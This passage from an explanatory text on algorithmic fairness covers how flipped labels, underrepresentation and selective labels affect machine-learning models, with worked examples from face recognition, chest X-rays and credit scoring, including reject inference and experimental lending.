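| In work, non-white people (Folktables) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Good credit risk, people aged 25 or under (German) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Disease present, women (NIH chest X-rays) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Tumour present, dark skin (Fitzpatrick17k photographs) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

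Removing 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference in any of the eight pairings. Flipping 20 per cent of the group's positive labels widened the gap significantly in four of them. For women, the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.21 in Adult and from 0.01 to 0.09 in the chest X-rays. In the other four pairings, the change was small compared with the variation between runs. That variation was very large for the German loans, where the gap with unaltered data was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

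Removing a group completely had a different effect from removing most of it. With no women in the training data, the gap for women in Adult rose to 0.21, the same gap that flipping a fifth of their positive labels had caused. One likely reason is that the records include a field for family relationship, and the value "wife" almost never appears in men's records. A model trained only on men therefore has almost no examples from which to learn how that value relates to the label, but even a few hundred women would provide enough.

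Removing 80 per cent of a group and flipping 20 per cent of its labels are changes of different kinds and sizes, so the table can't show which fault does more harm in practice without evidence of how common each one is. The runs also did not test selective loss, such as when a lender has records only for the applicants it approved, because the people who remained in the training data were still typical of their group.

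### Why proxies matter

If a model isn't given group membership, false labels can harm one group in particular only if the other features reveal it. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have the same income and job, and 60 in each group repaid their loans. An experimenter then changes 20 of group B's labels from "repaid" to "defaulted". If postcodes reveal the groups, the model will predict a 60 per cent chance of repayment for group A and 40 per cent for group B. If nothing reveals them, it will predict 50 per cent for everyone, so the false labels will lower group A's predictions too.

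Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. The score is the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On chest X-rays, a neural network scored 0.998 at telling men from women.

The results fit the explanation. Flipping every positive label for women in Adult cut the share of high-earning women whom the model correctly identified from 53 to 5 per cent, while the share for men fell only from 61 to 60. In Compas, a set of American criminal records with weak proxies for race, the same treatment cut the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model correctly identified from 68 to 7 per cent among Black defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent among white defendants. The gap between the groups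 narrowed slightly, from 17 to 15 percentage points, but the model became nearly useless for both. Another type of model identified nobody in either group, so its gap was zero.

Eight pairings are too few to establish a pattern, but Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within individual datasets. They removed the feature most closely tied to the group, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining features no longer predicted group membership. As the proxies weakened, flipped labels widened the gap less. This drop was larger in Adult than in Folktables, where the proxies were already weak.

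### Is it better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when a group's labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. They tested this by comparing the gap with the group removed to the gap with everyone included. With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller with the group removed in six of the eight results.

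Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. They were −0.11 ± 0.17 for Crime, −0.09 ± 0.17 for the German loans, −0.05 ± 0.08 for the skin photographs, −0.01 ± 0.08 for women in Adult, and −0.01 ± 0.06 for Folktables. An average over ten runs varies less than a single run, but the paper reports no significance test for this comparison. Only the difference for unmarried people in Adult, −0.13 ± 0.06, clearly exceeded the variation, and for that group removal had narrowed the gap even when the labels were correct (−0.07 ± 0.05).

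The figures also conflict with others in the same paper. Removing a group also removes its flipped labels, so each result should equal the difference between two columns of the table above. That difference is −0.03 (0.06 − 0.09) for the chest X-rays and −0.05 (0.16 − 0.21) for Compas, but the paper reports +0.03 and +0.02. The experiments do support the weaker claim that adding more people with biased labels often fails to help their group.

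### When a group's share of the data matters

Research on faces contributed much to the idea that underrepresentation does serious harm. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and had three commercial systems classify each person's gender. Each system misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. In two face datasets commonly used at the time, roughly 80 and 86 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had released new versions whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

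These audits tested finished products and did not vary the training data, so they show a large difference in performance but do not prove that underrepresentation caused it. Underrepresentation is still a plausible cause, and the closest case in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues also suggests this. Removing skin photographs of people with dark skin had no significant effect on the equal opportunity gap. But on a measure that also counts false alarms, the model went from about equally accurate for both groups to about 4 percentage points worse for dark skin when 80 per cent of those photographs were removed.

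Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to predict when more data will help. They split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts. Noise is the error that remains because the features don't determine the outcome. Bias, in the statistician's sense, arises when the type of model can't fit a group's pattern. Variance is the error that comes from having learned from one particular sample, and it's the part that shrinks as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error rate typically follows a curve of the form

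error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of cases from the group and δ is the error that no amount of similar data will remove.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10. With 10,000 cases the error rate is 11 per cent, and removing 80 per cent of them raises it only to about 12 per cent. With 100 cases the error rate is 20 per cent, and removing 80 per cent raises it to about 32 per cent. The number of people left in the data therefore matters more than their share. The version of Adult that Chen and colleagues used has 32,561 records. About a third of the people are women, so well over a thousand women would remain in the training set after an 80 per cent cut, which is plenty for a simple model with a dozen features.

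A group can also benefit from other groups' records. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's records. Pooling records helps if the features predict the outcome in the same way for everyone. It fails for the part-time workers described earlier, because part-time work predicted default among men but not among women, and it may fail for images in which the groups look different.

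Ceccon and colleagues' finding should therefore hold for large tabular datasets whose groups follow similar patterns. Underrepresentation is more dangerous when few cases remain, when a group's pattern differs from the others, or when the missing people differ from those who remain. Even when underrepresentation does little harm in training, the shortage of cases makes it hard to check how well a model works for the group. Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving scarce, high-quality records for testing, and they warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

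### Testing fairness methods on correct labels

Many papers report that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan argued in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that this drop in accuracy may be an artefact of testing. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, a model that corrects the bias will appear to make mistakes.

Wick and colleagues simulated data in which each person had two labels, a correct one and a biased one. They also took the Compas records, treated the reoffending labels as correct, and added biased versions. They trained models on the biased labels, penalising some for favouring one group. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate when scored on the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored on the correct ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

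This result depends on assuming that the groups are equal. Wick and colleagues built that assumption into the simulated data and enforced it in Compas by choosing test cases so that both groups had the same rate of reoffending. When they left the Compas test cases unchanged, fairness reduced accuracy at low levels of added label bias and improved it only once the added bias was large enough.

In a second experiment they kept the label bias at 20 per cent and also made people with good labels less likely to appear in the disadvantaged group's training data. This time the missing people were not typical of their group, and an ordinary model became increasingly unfair to that group. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. One of these was reweighing, which gives more weight to some combinations of group and label so that the two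 appear unrelated. Favier and colleagues conclude instead that reweighing does address selection bias but not label bias, as their formulas predict. This experiment combined both biases, so it is a poor test of either one alone.

The only method that stayed fair throughout required equal average predictions across groups on a separate set of unlabeled people, chosen without selection bias. A reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, called the assumption that such a set is available "a critical limitation" and doubted that these people would be easy to find. A lender is better placed than most because it may have kept the applications of people it refused, but it would still have to assume that the groups are equally creditworthy.

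Simulated prejudice may not resemble real prejudice, so Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected biased judgments from people. They started with an existing dataset on students' habits and exam results, gave participants limited information about each student, and asked them to guess the grade. They expected stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature to lower the guesses for boys, and an early study confirmed this bias. Each student in the finished dataset has an outcome label from the exam and a biased label from the guesses.

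*ABCFair* (2024), which compares fairness methods on this dataset, found the pattern that Wick and colleagues had simulated. The models were trained on the guesses. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on other guesses, but more accurate when scored on the exam results. The methods that best balanced fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the exam results, so a developer who only has biased labels could choose the wrong method.

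This is strong evidence against trusting accuracy on biased labels, but it comes from one dataset about students, and the guesses had no consequences for them. Lenders and Calders also assume the exam is fair because every student had a chance to show what they could do. If teachers' low expectations had led some boys to study less, their scores would accurately reflect the effect, and the "fair" label would contain historical bias.

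### Finding biased labels without correct ones

Most developers have only one label for each case, and some recent methods aim to detect label bias in that situation. As the previous section showed, several distortions can fit the same data, so each method assumes something about what correct data would look like.

Ceccon and colleagues look at how well a model separates positive from negative cases, using a measure that averages two comparisons. The first compares groups on how often the model ranks a positive case above a negative one from the same group. The second uses pairs from different groups, and compares how often the model ranks advantaged positives above disadvantaged negatives with how often it ranks disadvantaged positives above advantaged negatives. Randomly flipping labels makes positives and negatives in the disadvantaged group harder to separate, so the measure should rise.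 It did in nearly all the datasets, though only slightly in Compas.

The method assumes that correct labels would be about equally easy to predict in each group, which is often false. Thin credit files make some borrowers harder to assess even if every repayment is recorded correctly. The measure could also miss a loan officer's prejudice if he applied it consistently, because a model can learn his rule and separate his approvals from his refusals perfectly. In the unaltered Adult data, it indicated considerable label bias against unmarried people, but the paper has no second record of their incomes to confirm this. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from data that correctly record a difference between groups.

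A second approach is to search for individual labeling errors. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimate how much each training case contributes to a model's mistakes. For every test case the model gets wrong, they calculate whether giving a training case slightly more weight would make the error worse. They treat training cases that repeatedly do so as possibly mislabeled.

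They tried this on images of handwritten digits after relabelling 20 per cent of the nines as fours. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90 per cent of the false labels and only 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. The results were weaker on chest X-rays after they changed 20 per cent of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The method needs correct test labels because it starts from the model's mistakes. If the test labels had the same bias, a model that reproduced the bias would seem to make no mistakes. The errors in both experiments affected one digit or one diagnosis, not a demographic group.

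*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses no correct labels at any stage. In segmentation, a person marks which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a skin lesion. Parikh and colleagues train a model on some of the images, apply it to the others, and flag the pixels where its confident prediction differs from the annotator's label. They then compare the groups to see which have more suspected errors in their outlines and whether those outlines are too large or too small.

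This method treats the model's confident predictions as a stand-in for the truth, although the model learned from the same annotators. Parikh and colleagues call the results proxy estimates and note that they may reflect the model's systematic errors. To correct the bias, a developer must also choose a reference group with cleaner labels. An automatic version picks the group that the model learns more easily at the start of training, but that group may have easier images rather than cleaner labels. For a set of skin photographs with only one outline per image, Parikh and colleagues say that the differences they observed can't be attributed to label error alone.

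### What the undamaged data already contain

Whether the flipped labels described so far represent historical or measurement bias depends on what the researcher treats as the truth. *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 paper by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, reprinted in Baumann's thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, makes this choice explicit. It presents a program that generates artificial data, for example about loan applicants, with separate settings for historical and measurement bias.

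*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), which reuses the program, lists one setting that shifts the label itself, so that fewer people in the disadvantaged group repay, and another that shifts only the record of repayment. Each setting has no effect at zero. Because the program generates both actual and recorded repayments, a researcher can test a model against either.

Real datasets seldom offer that choice. Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" test set to mean only a random sample of the original data. In the Adult dataset, 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women had high incomes. If discrimination lowered some of the women's pay, their low incomes still count as the right answers, and a model that predicts them counts as accurate. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding bias to data that may already contain some.

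The original labels may contain errors too. A computer program extracted the diagnoses in the NIH dataset from radiologists' written reports. Wick and colleagues observe that the reoffending label in Compas covers only two years and is accurate only if every crime is detected, but they had to treat it as correct to run their experiment.

Legast, Fouss and Calders reduce this problem by starting from real datasets that show little discrimination and adding label or selection bias to them. They found that how well a fairness method worked depended on the type of bias and other characteristics of the dataset. Similar recorded rates across groups make it more plausible that the original data are fair, but they don't prove it, since errors in the records could hide a real difference.

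Artificial bias is also more uniform than real bias. Random flipping affects every positive case in a group with the same probability, whereas a loan officer may distrust only some of the group's members. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built artificial medical datasets in which each fault was one that a particular fairness method was designed to correct. The methods generally reduced the disparities they targeted. But when Souligne and colleagues applied such methods to real records to predict strokes among patients with an irregular heartbeat, the results varied widely. Some combinations made the predictions both fairer and more accurate, while others had no effect or made matters worse.

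## Lending to applicants who would have been refused

A lender can lend to some applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. In the earlier example, the bank's files showed a repayment rate of 90 per cent for group B. Lending to the refused half as well would have revealed the true rate of 75 per cent. Lenders seldom do this because they expect to lose money. A few have done it, and their records show how much selective labels damage a credit model and how much of that damage statistical methods can repair.

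### How a model built on granted loans goes wrong

A lender scores its applicants, lends to those above a cutoff, waits a year or so to see who repays, and trains its next model on the results. Everyone in the new training data passed the old model, so few of them looked unlikely to repay. If the lender refused all unemployed applicants, the next model can't learn how unemployment affects repayment (Banasik and Crook, 2007, *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*). Other features may vary among borrowers, but over too narrow a range. For example, the repayment rate might rise with income in a nearly straight line among borrowers but drop steeply below the lowest income the lender accepted. A simple model will extend the straight line below that income and overestimate how many of the poorer applicants would repay.

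The cutoff can also be wrong when the ranking is right. Suppose the lender sets it so that the number of predicted defaulters equals the number of actual defaulters in its records. That cutoff suits approved borrowers, but the default rate would be higher among all applicants.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because each new model determines whose outcomes the lender observes. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining. The model improved as borrowers accumulated, but it still performed worse than a model trained on every applicant's outcomes. On average, the share of bad loans among the applicants it would approve was 6 percentage points higher.

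Sometimes a whole range of applicants is missing from the loan records. In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counted 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660, or 46 per cent of the total, and none of them led to a loan. Anyone who uses these records to estimate how those applicants would have repaid has to assume that the pattern above 660 continues below it. The recorded amounts are also not directly comparable, because a rejected application shows the full sum requested, while the credit department may have reduced the amount shown for an issued loan.

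### When an officer overrides the score

Statisticians classify missing outcomes by what determines whether they are missing. As before, X stands for the recorded features, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Z = 1 for a granted loan. If the lender decided every application by tossing a coin, outcomes would be missing completely at random:

P(Z = 1 | X, Y) = P(Z = 1).

They are missing at random if approval depends on the recorded features but, among people with the same features, has nothing to do with who would repay:

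P(Z = 1 | X, Y) = P(Z = 1 | X).

This is another way of writing the condition given earlier. Outcomes are missing not at random if

P(Z = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(Z = 1 | X).

An officer who overrides the score can cause this. Suppose 100 applicants have identical features and all pass the scorecard. The officer checks the court register, finds that 20 of them have a county court judgment (a British court order to pay a debt), and refuses those 20. Nobody adds the judgments to the data. Of the 80 who get loans, 72 repay, or 90 per cent. Of the 20 he refused, 10 would have repaid. The true rate for the 100 is

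P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, Z = 1) P(Z = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, Z = 0) P(Z = 0 | X)

= 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.82.

The bank can get every number in this sum except the 0.50 from its records, so a model trained on the 80 loans will predict 90 per cent for anyone with these features.

Banasik and Crook show that an override does no such harm if the new model's features include the facts the officer used, because outcomes are then missing at random again. Outcomes can also be missing not at random at a fully automated lender, if its old scorecard used a feature that affects repayment and the new one leaves it out. Kozodoi and colleagues give new privacy rules and a change of data provider as possible reasons for dropping a feature.

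The lender usually can't tell from its records which situation it is in, because the test would require the missing outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and saw 169 of those default. The paper reproduces an earlier analysis that corrected these data for selection, and concludes that the data do not identify the selection bias the correction is meant to remove.

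### Methods for filling in the missing outcomes

The crudest form of reject inference counts every refused applicant as a default. For the 100 applicants above, this would give a repayment rate of 72 per cent instead of 82, and the error grows with the number of refused applicants who would have repaid.

Reweighting, which credit analysts also call augmentation, makes some borrowers count more than others. The analyst sorts applicants into bands by their estimated chance of acceptance. In a band with A accepted and R refused applicants, each accepted one receives the weight

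(R + A)/A.

If a lender accepted 50 applicants in a band and refused 150, reweighting counts each accepted borrower four times so that the 50 represent all 200. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that within the band, refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted ones. Reweighting can't be used for bands where the lender accepted nobody, because there are no outcomes to weight.

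In extrapolation, the analyst uses a model trained on borrowers to label the refused applicants as good or bad, then trains a second model on both groups. The second model tends to reproduce the first model's predictions, since the added labels came from the first. In a variant called parcelling, the analyst assigns the refused applicants in each score band a higher default rate than the borrowers in that band had. Parcelling can work when outcomes are missing not at random, if the analyst guesses the extra risk correctly.

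Selection models based on the economist James Heckman's work fit two equations together, one for acceptance and one for repayment, and estimate the correlation between their errors. If applicants who were accepted despite a low predicted chance of acceptance also repay better than predicted, the lender probably knew something that the records omit, and the model lowers its repayment predictions for refused applicants. The method relies on assumptions about how the errors are distributed. In Banasik and Crook's analysis, it helps only when facts missing from the records influenced acceptance and also affect repayment.

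Self-learning gradually adds refused applicants to the training data. The lender uses a model trained on borrowers to label only the refused applicants whose predicted outcomes are most certain, retrains the model with those cases included, and repeats the cycle. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version called bias-aware self-learning. It leaves out refused applicants who look unlike any borrower, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who look just like borrowers, because they add little information. It also labels more of the added cases as bad than as good, and stops when the estimated performance no longer improves.

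Some lenders look up how refused applicants handled credit from other companies. This provides real outcomes rather than guesses, but the outcomes come from different loans, and there are none for applicants whom every lender refused. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, studied this practice using a nationally representative sample of credit-bureau records and found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts.

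### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

Banasik and Crook had rare data on 12,208 applicants from a lender that occasionally accepted almost everybody to learn about the people it normally refused. The lender also indicated whom it would have accepted under its usual rules. In a working paper on the same data, *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, they say that the applications date from 1997 and that an account counted as bad if the lender sent it for debt recovery within 12 months. The lender had turned away some people when they first enquired, but Crook and Banasik believe there were very few.

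They compared models using the AUC (area under the curve). Like the proxy-strength score in the previous section, it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, but here it is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one. When tested on all kinds of applicants, a model trained only on people the lender would normally have accepted had an AUC of 0.782, and a model trained on everyone had 0.784. Even perfect knowledge of the refused applicants' outcomes would therefore have barely improved the ranking.

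Banasik and Crook think the lender's lenient cutoff explains this. The lender would normally have accepted two thirds of the applicants, and nearly 30 per cent of those turned out to be bad payers, so the accepted group already contained plenty of examples of them. To see what a stricter lender would face, they built an artificial acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. Good payers made up 89 per cent of the top fifth and 45 per cent of the bottom fifth. They then trained models as if the lender had accepted only the top fifth, the top two fifths, and so on.

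| Applicants accepted | AUC, tested on accepted | AUC, tested on all | Correctly classified, accepted | Correctly classified, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.865 | 0.782 | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| Top two fifths | 0.825 | 0.793 | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Top three fifths | 0.818 | 0.801 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| Top four fifths | 0.811 | 0.804 | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Everyone | 0.805 | 0.805 | 73.7% | 73.7% |

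With the strictest cutoff, the missing outcomes reduced the model's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. That is a substantial loss, because predicting that everyone would repay would have been right 66.6 per cent of the time. Most of the loss came from the cutoff. If the lender had known what share of all applicants were good payers and set its cutoff accordingly, the same model would have classified 72.6 per cent correctly.

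The methods for recovering the loss did badly. Extrapolation changed almost nothing, and Crook and Banasik call it "both useless and harmless". The Heckman-type model had an AUC of 0.784, the same as the equivalent model without the correction, because the errors in its two equations were hardly correlated. Reweighting lowered the AUC for the strictest cutoff from 0.782 to 0.736.

Banasik and Crook's breakdown of the weights helps to explain the damage. The training data contained 1,289 accepted and 5,157 refused applicants. Only 167 of the accepted applicants had files that looked like those of refused applicants, and the weighting used those 167 to represent all 5,157. But 150 of the 167, or 90 per cent, were good payers, compared with 61 per cent of the refused applicants.

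The acceptance rule in these experiments was artificial, and the data cover one credit product in the 1990s. A lender with more informative overrides might gain more from a selection model. But Banasik and Crook note that such a lender could rarely measure the gain, because it would not know how the people it refused would have paid.

### Random loans at Monedo

Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked for the online lender Monedo during the research, used newer and far more detailed data. Monedo made small loans in Spain and recorded 2,409 features for each application. The data include 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refusals and a separate sample of 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. By this definition, 39 per cent of the ordinary loans and 66 per cent of the random ones were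 bad.

These figures can't all describe the same pool of applicants. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had paid badly, along with 39 per cent of the 39,579 accepted, the overall rate would be only 58 per cent. The paper gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20 to 40 per cent, which would fit the 66 per cent, so the file of refusals is probably incomplete. The random loans are still the better guide to what applicants were like.

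Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with different kinds of reject inference and tested them on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved the best-scoring applicants, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All counted as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
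| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a fixed cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman model in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and prevented about 2 bad loans in every 100 approved. Counting refused applicants as defaulters did far more harm than leaving them out. Reweighting helped slightly in this data, unlike in Banasik and Crook's, so its effect seems to depend on the lender.

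Monedo approved loans automatically, which makes it more plausible that outcomes were missing at random and may be why the Heckman-type models helped so little. In the simulations, the Heckman model outperformed self-learning once officers overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues consider that many overrides implausible at lenders that rely on automation, but possible at some banks.

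### Why testing suffers more than training

Judging the model on accepted clients alone caused much larger errors. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several estimates of a model's performance with its actual performance on the random loans. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) of each estimate.

| Test method | Error in AUC | Error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted clients only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
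| Accepted clients, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Accepted and refused, with simulated outcomes | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

An AUC error of 0.123 is more than six times the improvement from the best training method. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates from accepted clients as overoptimistic. In their simulated lending market, the estimated share of bad loans was about 1 per cent, but the true share was 21 per cent. Crook and Banasik had already found the same kind of error, which they named "accept analysis delusion". In their data, a lender that accepted only the top fifth of applicants would have believed its model was right 89 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 70 per cent of the time.

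Suppose applicants with strong files repay 95 per cent of the time and applicants with weak files 50 per cent, and a model has learned both figures exactly. It predicts that everyone will repay. If 90 per cent of past borrowers had strong files, the prediction is right for 90.5 per cent of them. If only half of all applicants have strong files, it is right for 72.5 per cent of applicants. Testing the model on past borrowers therefore overstates its accuracy for all applicants by 18 percentage points, even though its estimates of both repayment rates are correct.

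Training requires only the repayment rate for each kind of applicant, which can be estimated from approved borrowers if outcomes are missing at random and every kind is represented among them. A test result is an average over all kinds, so it also depends on how common each kind is. In principle, reweighting the approved borrowers should correct the mix, but the weights are hard to estimate with thousands of features, and reweighting can't represent kinds of applicants the lender never accepted.

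The method in the last row of the table adds the refused applicants to the test set. It draws a random outcome for each one using the default risk an earlier scorecard assigned, so someone with a 70 per cent risk counts as defaulting in about 70 of 100 draws. It then calculates the model's performance for each set of draws and averages the results. In simulations, this remained better than ignoring refused applicants even when the earlier scores were very inaccurate. The lender must have kept the refused applicants' files, which Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge raises privacy questions.

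In the version of the paper published in the *European Journal of Operational Research*, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) estimate that better training would raise the expected return on each dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and better testing by up to 5.76, because a lender that knows its true default rate can choose a more profitable approval rate.

### Gaps between groups

Accuracy in both sets of experimental loans was measured over all applicants, so the results don't show whether errors fall more heavily on one group. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) examines this question using 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The paper groups applicants by region.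 The most disadvantaged quarter of regions accounted for 21.7 per cent of applications but 19.7 per cent of funded loans.

Nobody knew how the unfunded applicants would have repaid. Coston and colleagues therefore estimated each person's chances of funding and of default from the real records, and used them to generate artificial decisions and outcomes for everyone. They trained models on the cases funded in this artificial data and measured the difference between the regions in average predicted risk. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the difference among all applicants, whichever method had produced the model. It also overstated the AUC of models trained only on funded cases.

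The exercise is based on the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, so it does not cover cases where loan officers act on unrecorded facts. But the difference in average predicted risk depends only on the model's scores, so a bank that keeps its refused applications can measure it for all applicants without knowing the missing outcomes.

Equal opportunity is harder to check, because it compares acceptance rates among people who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a lender who measures it on accepted applicants will always find perfect equality. Everyone in that sample was accepted, so the acceptance rate among those who repay is 100 per cent in both groups.

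Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can introduce a gap of its own. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender compares the share of good payers in two groups, the gap it observes is

observed gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀,

where r is the share of a group that the lender refused and e is the average prediction error among those refused. Suppose the predictions are 10 percentage points too low for refused applicants in both groups, and the lender refused 60 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A. Group B's estimated share of good payers will then be 6 points too low and group A's 2 points too low. The same error per refused person makes group B look 4 points worse by comparison.

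*How Costly is Noise?* traced much of the noise in disadvantaged groups' credit scores to thin credit files, which lending more to those groups can't immediately fix. Blattner and Nelson linked credit reports for 50 million Americans to property and other records. To include refused mortgage applicants, they looked at whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Banks also lend more just before official examinations of their lending in local communities, so Blattner and Nelson used the additional borrowers to learn how people near the cutoff repay.

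The contents of the credit files, such as how many loans they covered and for how long, explained roughly half of the difference in accuracy between groups. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the market, the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times that of other applicants. They also describe a feedback loop in which people who can't get credit now will have thinner files later, which makes them harder to assess when they next apply. Past refusals can therefore make the features less informative as well as hide the labels.

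### Lending in order to learn

Blattner has suggested that banks experiment by approving some people with relatively low scores, and told Stanford GSB that some financial technology companies already do so. Computer scientists call this exploration. It can help a lender discover that it has underestimated a group's repayment, a mistake it would otherwise miss because it refuses the applicants and never sees whether they would have repaid. Overestimates come to light without exploration, when the loans fail. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proves, for its model of lending, that without exploration a biased cutoff can stay too high, so the lender approves too few people from minority groups.

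The same paper proposes limiting the cost with a second, lower cutoff. The lender approves everyone above the main cutoff, nobody below the lower one, and a fraction of those in between. As the new repayments come in, it revises the model and the cutoffs. This keeps the losses down, but the lender learns little about people far below its current standard.

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, instead limit the expected share of bad loans in each round. Suppose the limit is 15 per cent and a bank plans 1,000 loans, so it can accept 150 expected bad loans. If it makes 900 loans to familiar kinds of applicants with a 10 per cent default rate, it can expect 90 of those to go bad. It can then give the other 100 loans to kinds of applicants it knows little about, as long as it expects no more than 60 of them to go bad. In tests on the Adult and German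 credit datasets, the method found more of the good cases in every group, with slightly lower overall performance. The method is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the bank's original policy already did.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested exploration in a simulated market where a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. A lender that sought only profit approved good payers in the two groups at rates 38 percentage points apart. Three fairness methods that relied on accepted applicants' outcomes left a gap of at least 30 points, while the exploring lender reduced it to 3. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money. The profit-seeking lender ended with 1,625 and the exploring lender with 1,246, so fairness cost more than half of the gains. The theory requires that everyone the lender might refuse has had some chance of a loan, and LendingClub's rule at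 660 violated this condition. A version of the exploring lender that always refused the least promising applicants still kept the gap at 5 points.

These results come from simulations and standard datasets, whereas Monedo explored by making 1,967 real loans. About 1,300 of those borrowers fell at least three months behind. The lender lost money in exchange for information, but the borrowers were harmed too, and none of the accuracy figures include that harm.

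Reject inference may cost less than lending to these applicants, but it adds no new outcomes, and repeated use may make the model worse. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender keeps retraining on inferred labels, accuracy can rise while recall (the share of actual positive cases that the model finds) falls sharply.

### What random lending cannot show

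Approving applicants at random removes the lender's selection of borrowers, so a large enough trial shows how applicants of each kind repay. If group A then repays at 75 per cent and group B at 60, the lender knows that its refusals did not create the difference, but smaller savings and worse loan terms, both discussed earlier, could still be the cause.

Repayment can depend on the score itself. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* quotes research on a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave different credit scores to borrowers of similar risk. A score one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate over the following year by 76 per cent. The change took effect at the start of the pandemic, so the effect may differ in size in other years. The finding suggests that some people default partly because of how lenders have rated them.

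To measure the effect of its own loan terms, a lender would have to assign both approvals and interest rates at random. Applicants would still differ in family wealth, and a lending trial can't show how those differences arose.

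## Random assignment of judges, loan officers and audits

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. The lenient judges' records therefore show whether defendants returned to court, including some whom a stricter judge would have detained.

Suppose a court randomly assigns each defendant to one of two judges, and each judge hears 100 cases. Apart from chance differences, the two groups of defendants will be alike, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. The strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 12 fail to return for their hearing. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 fail to return.

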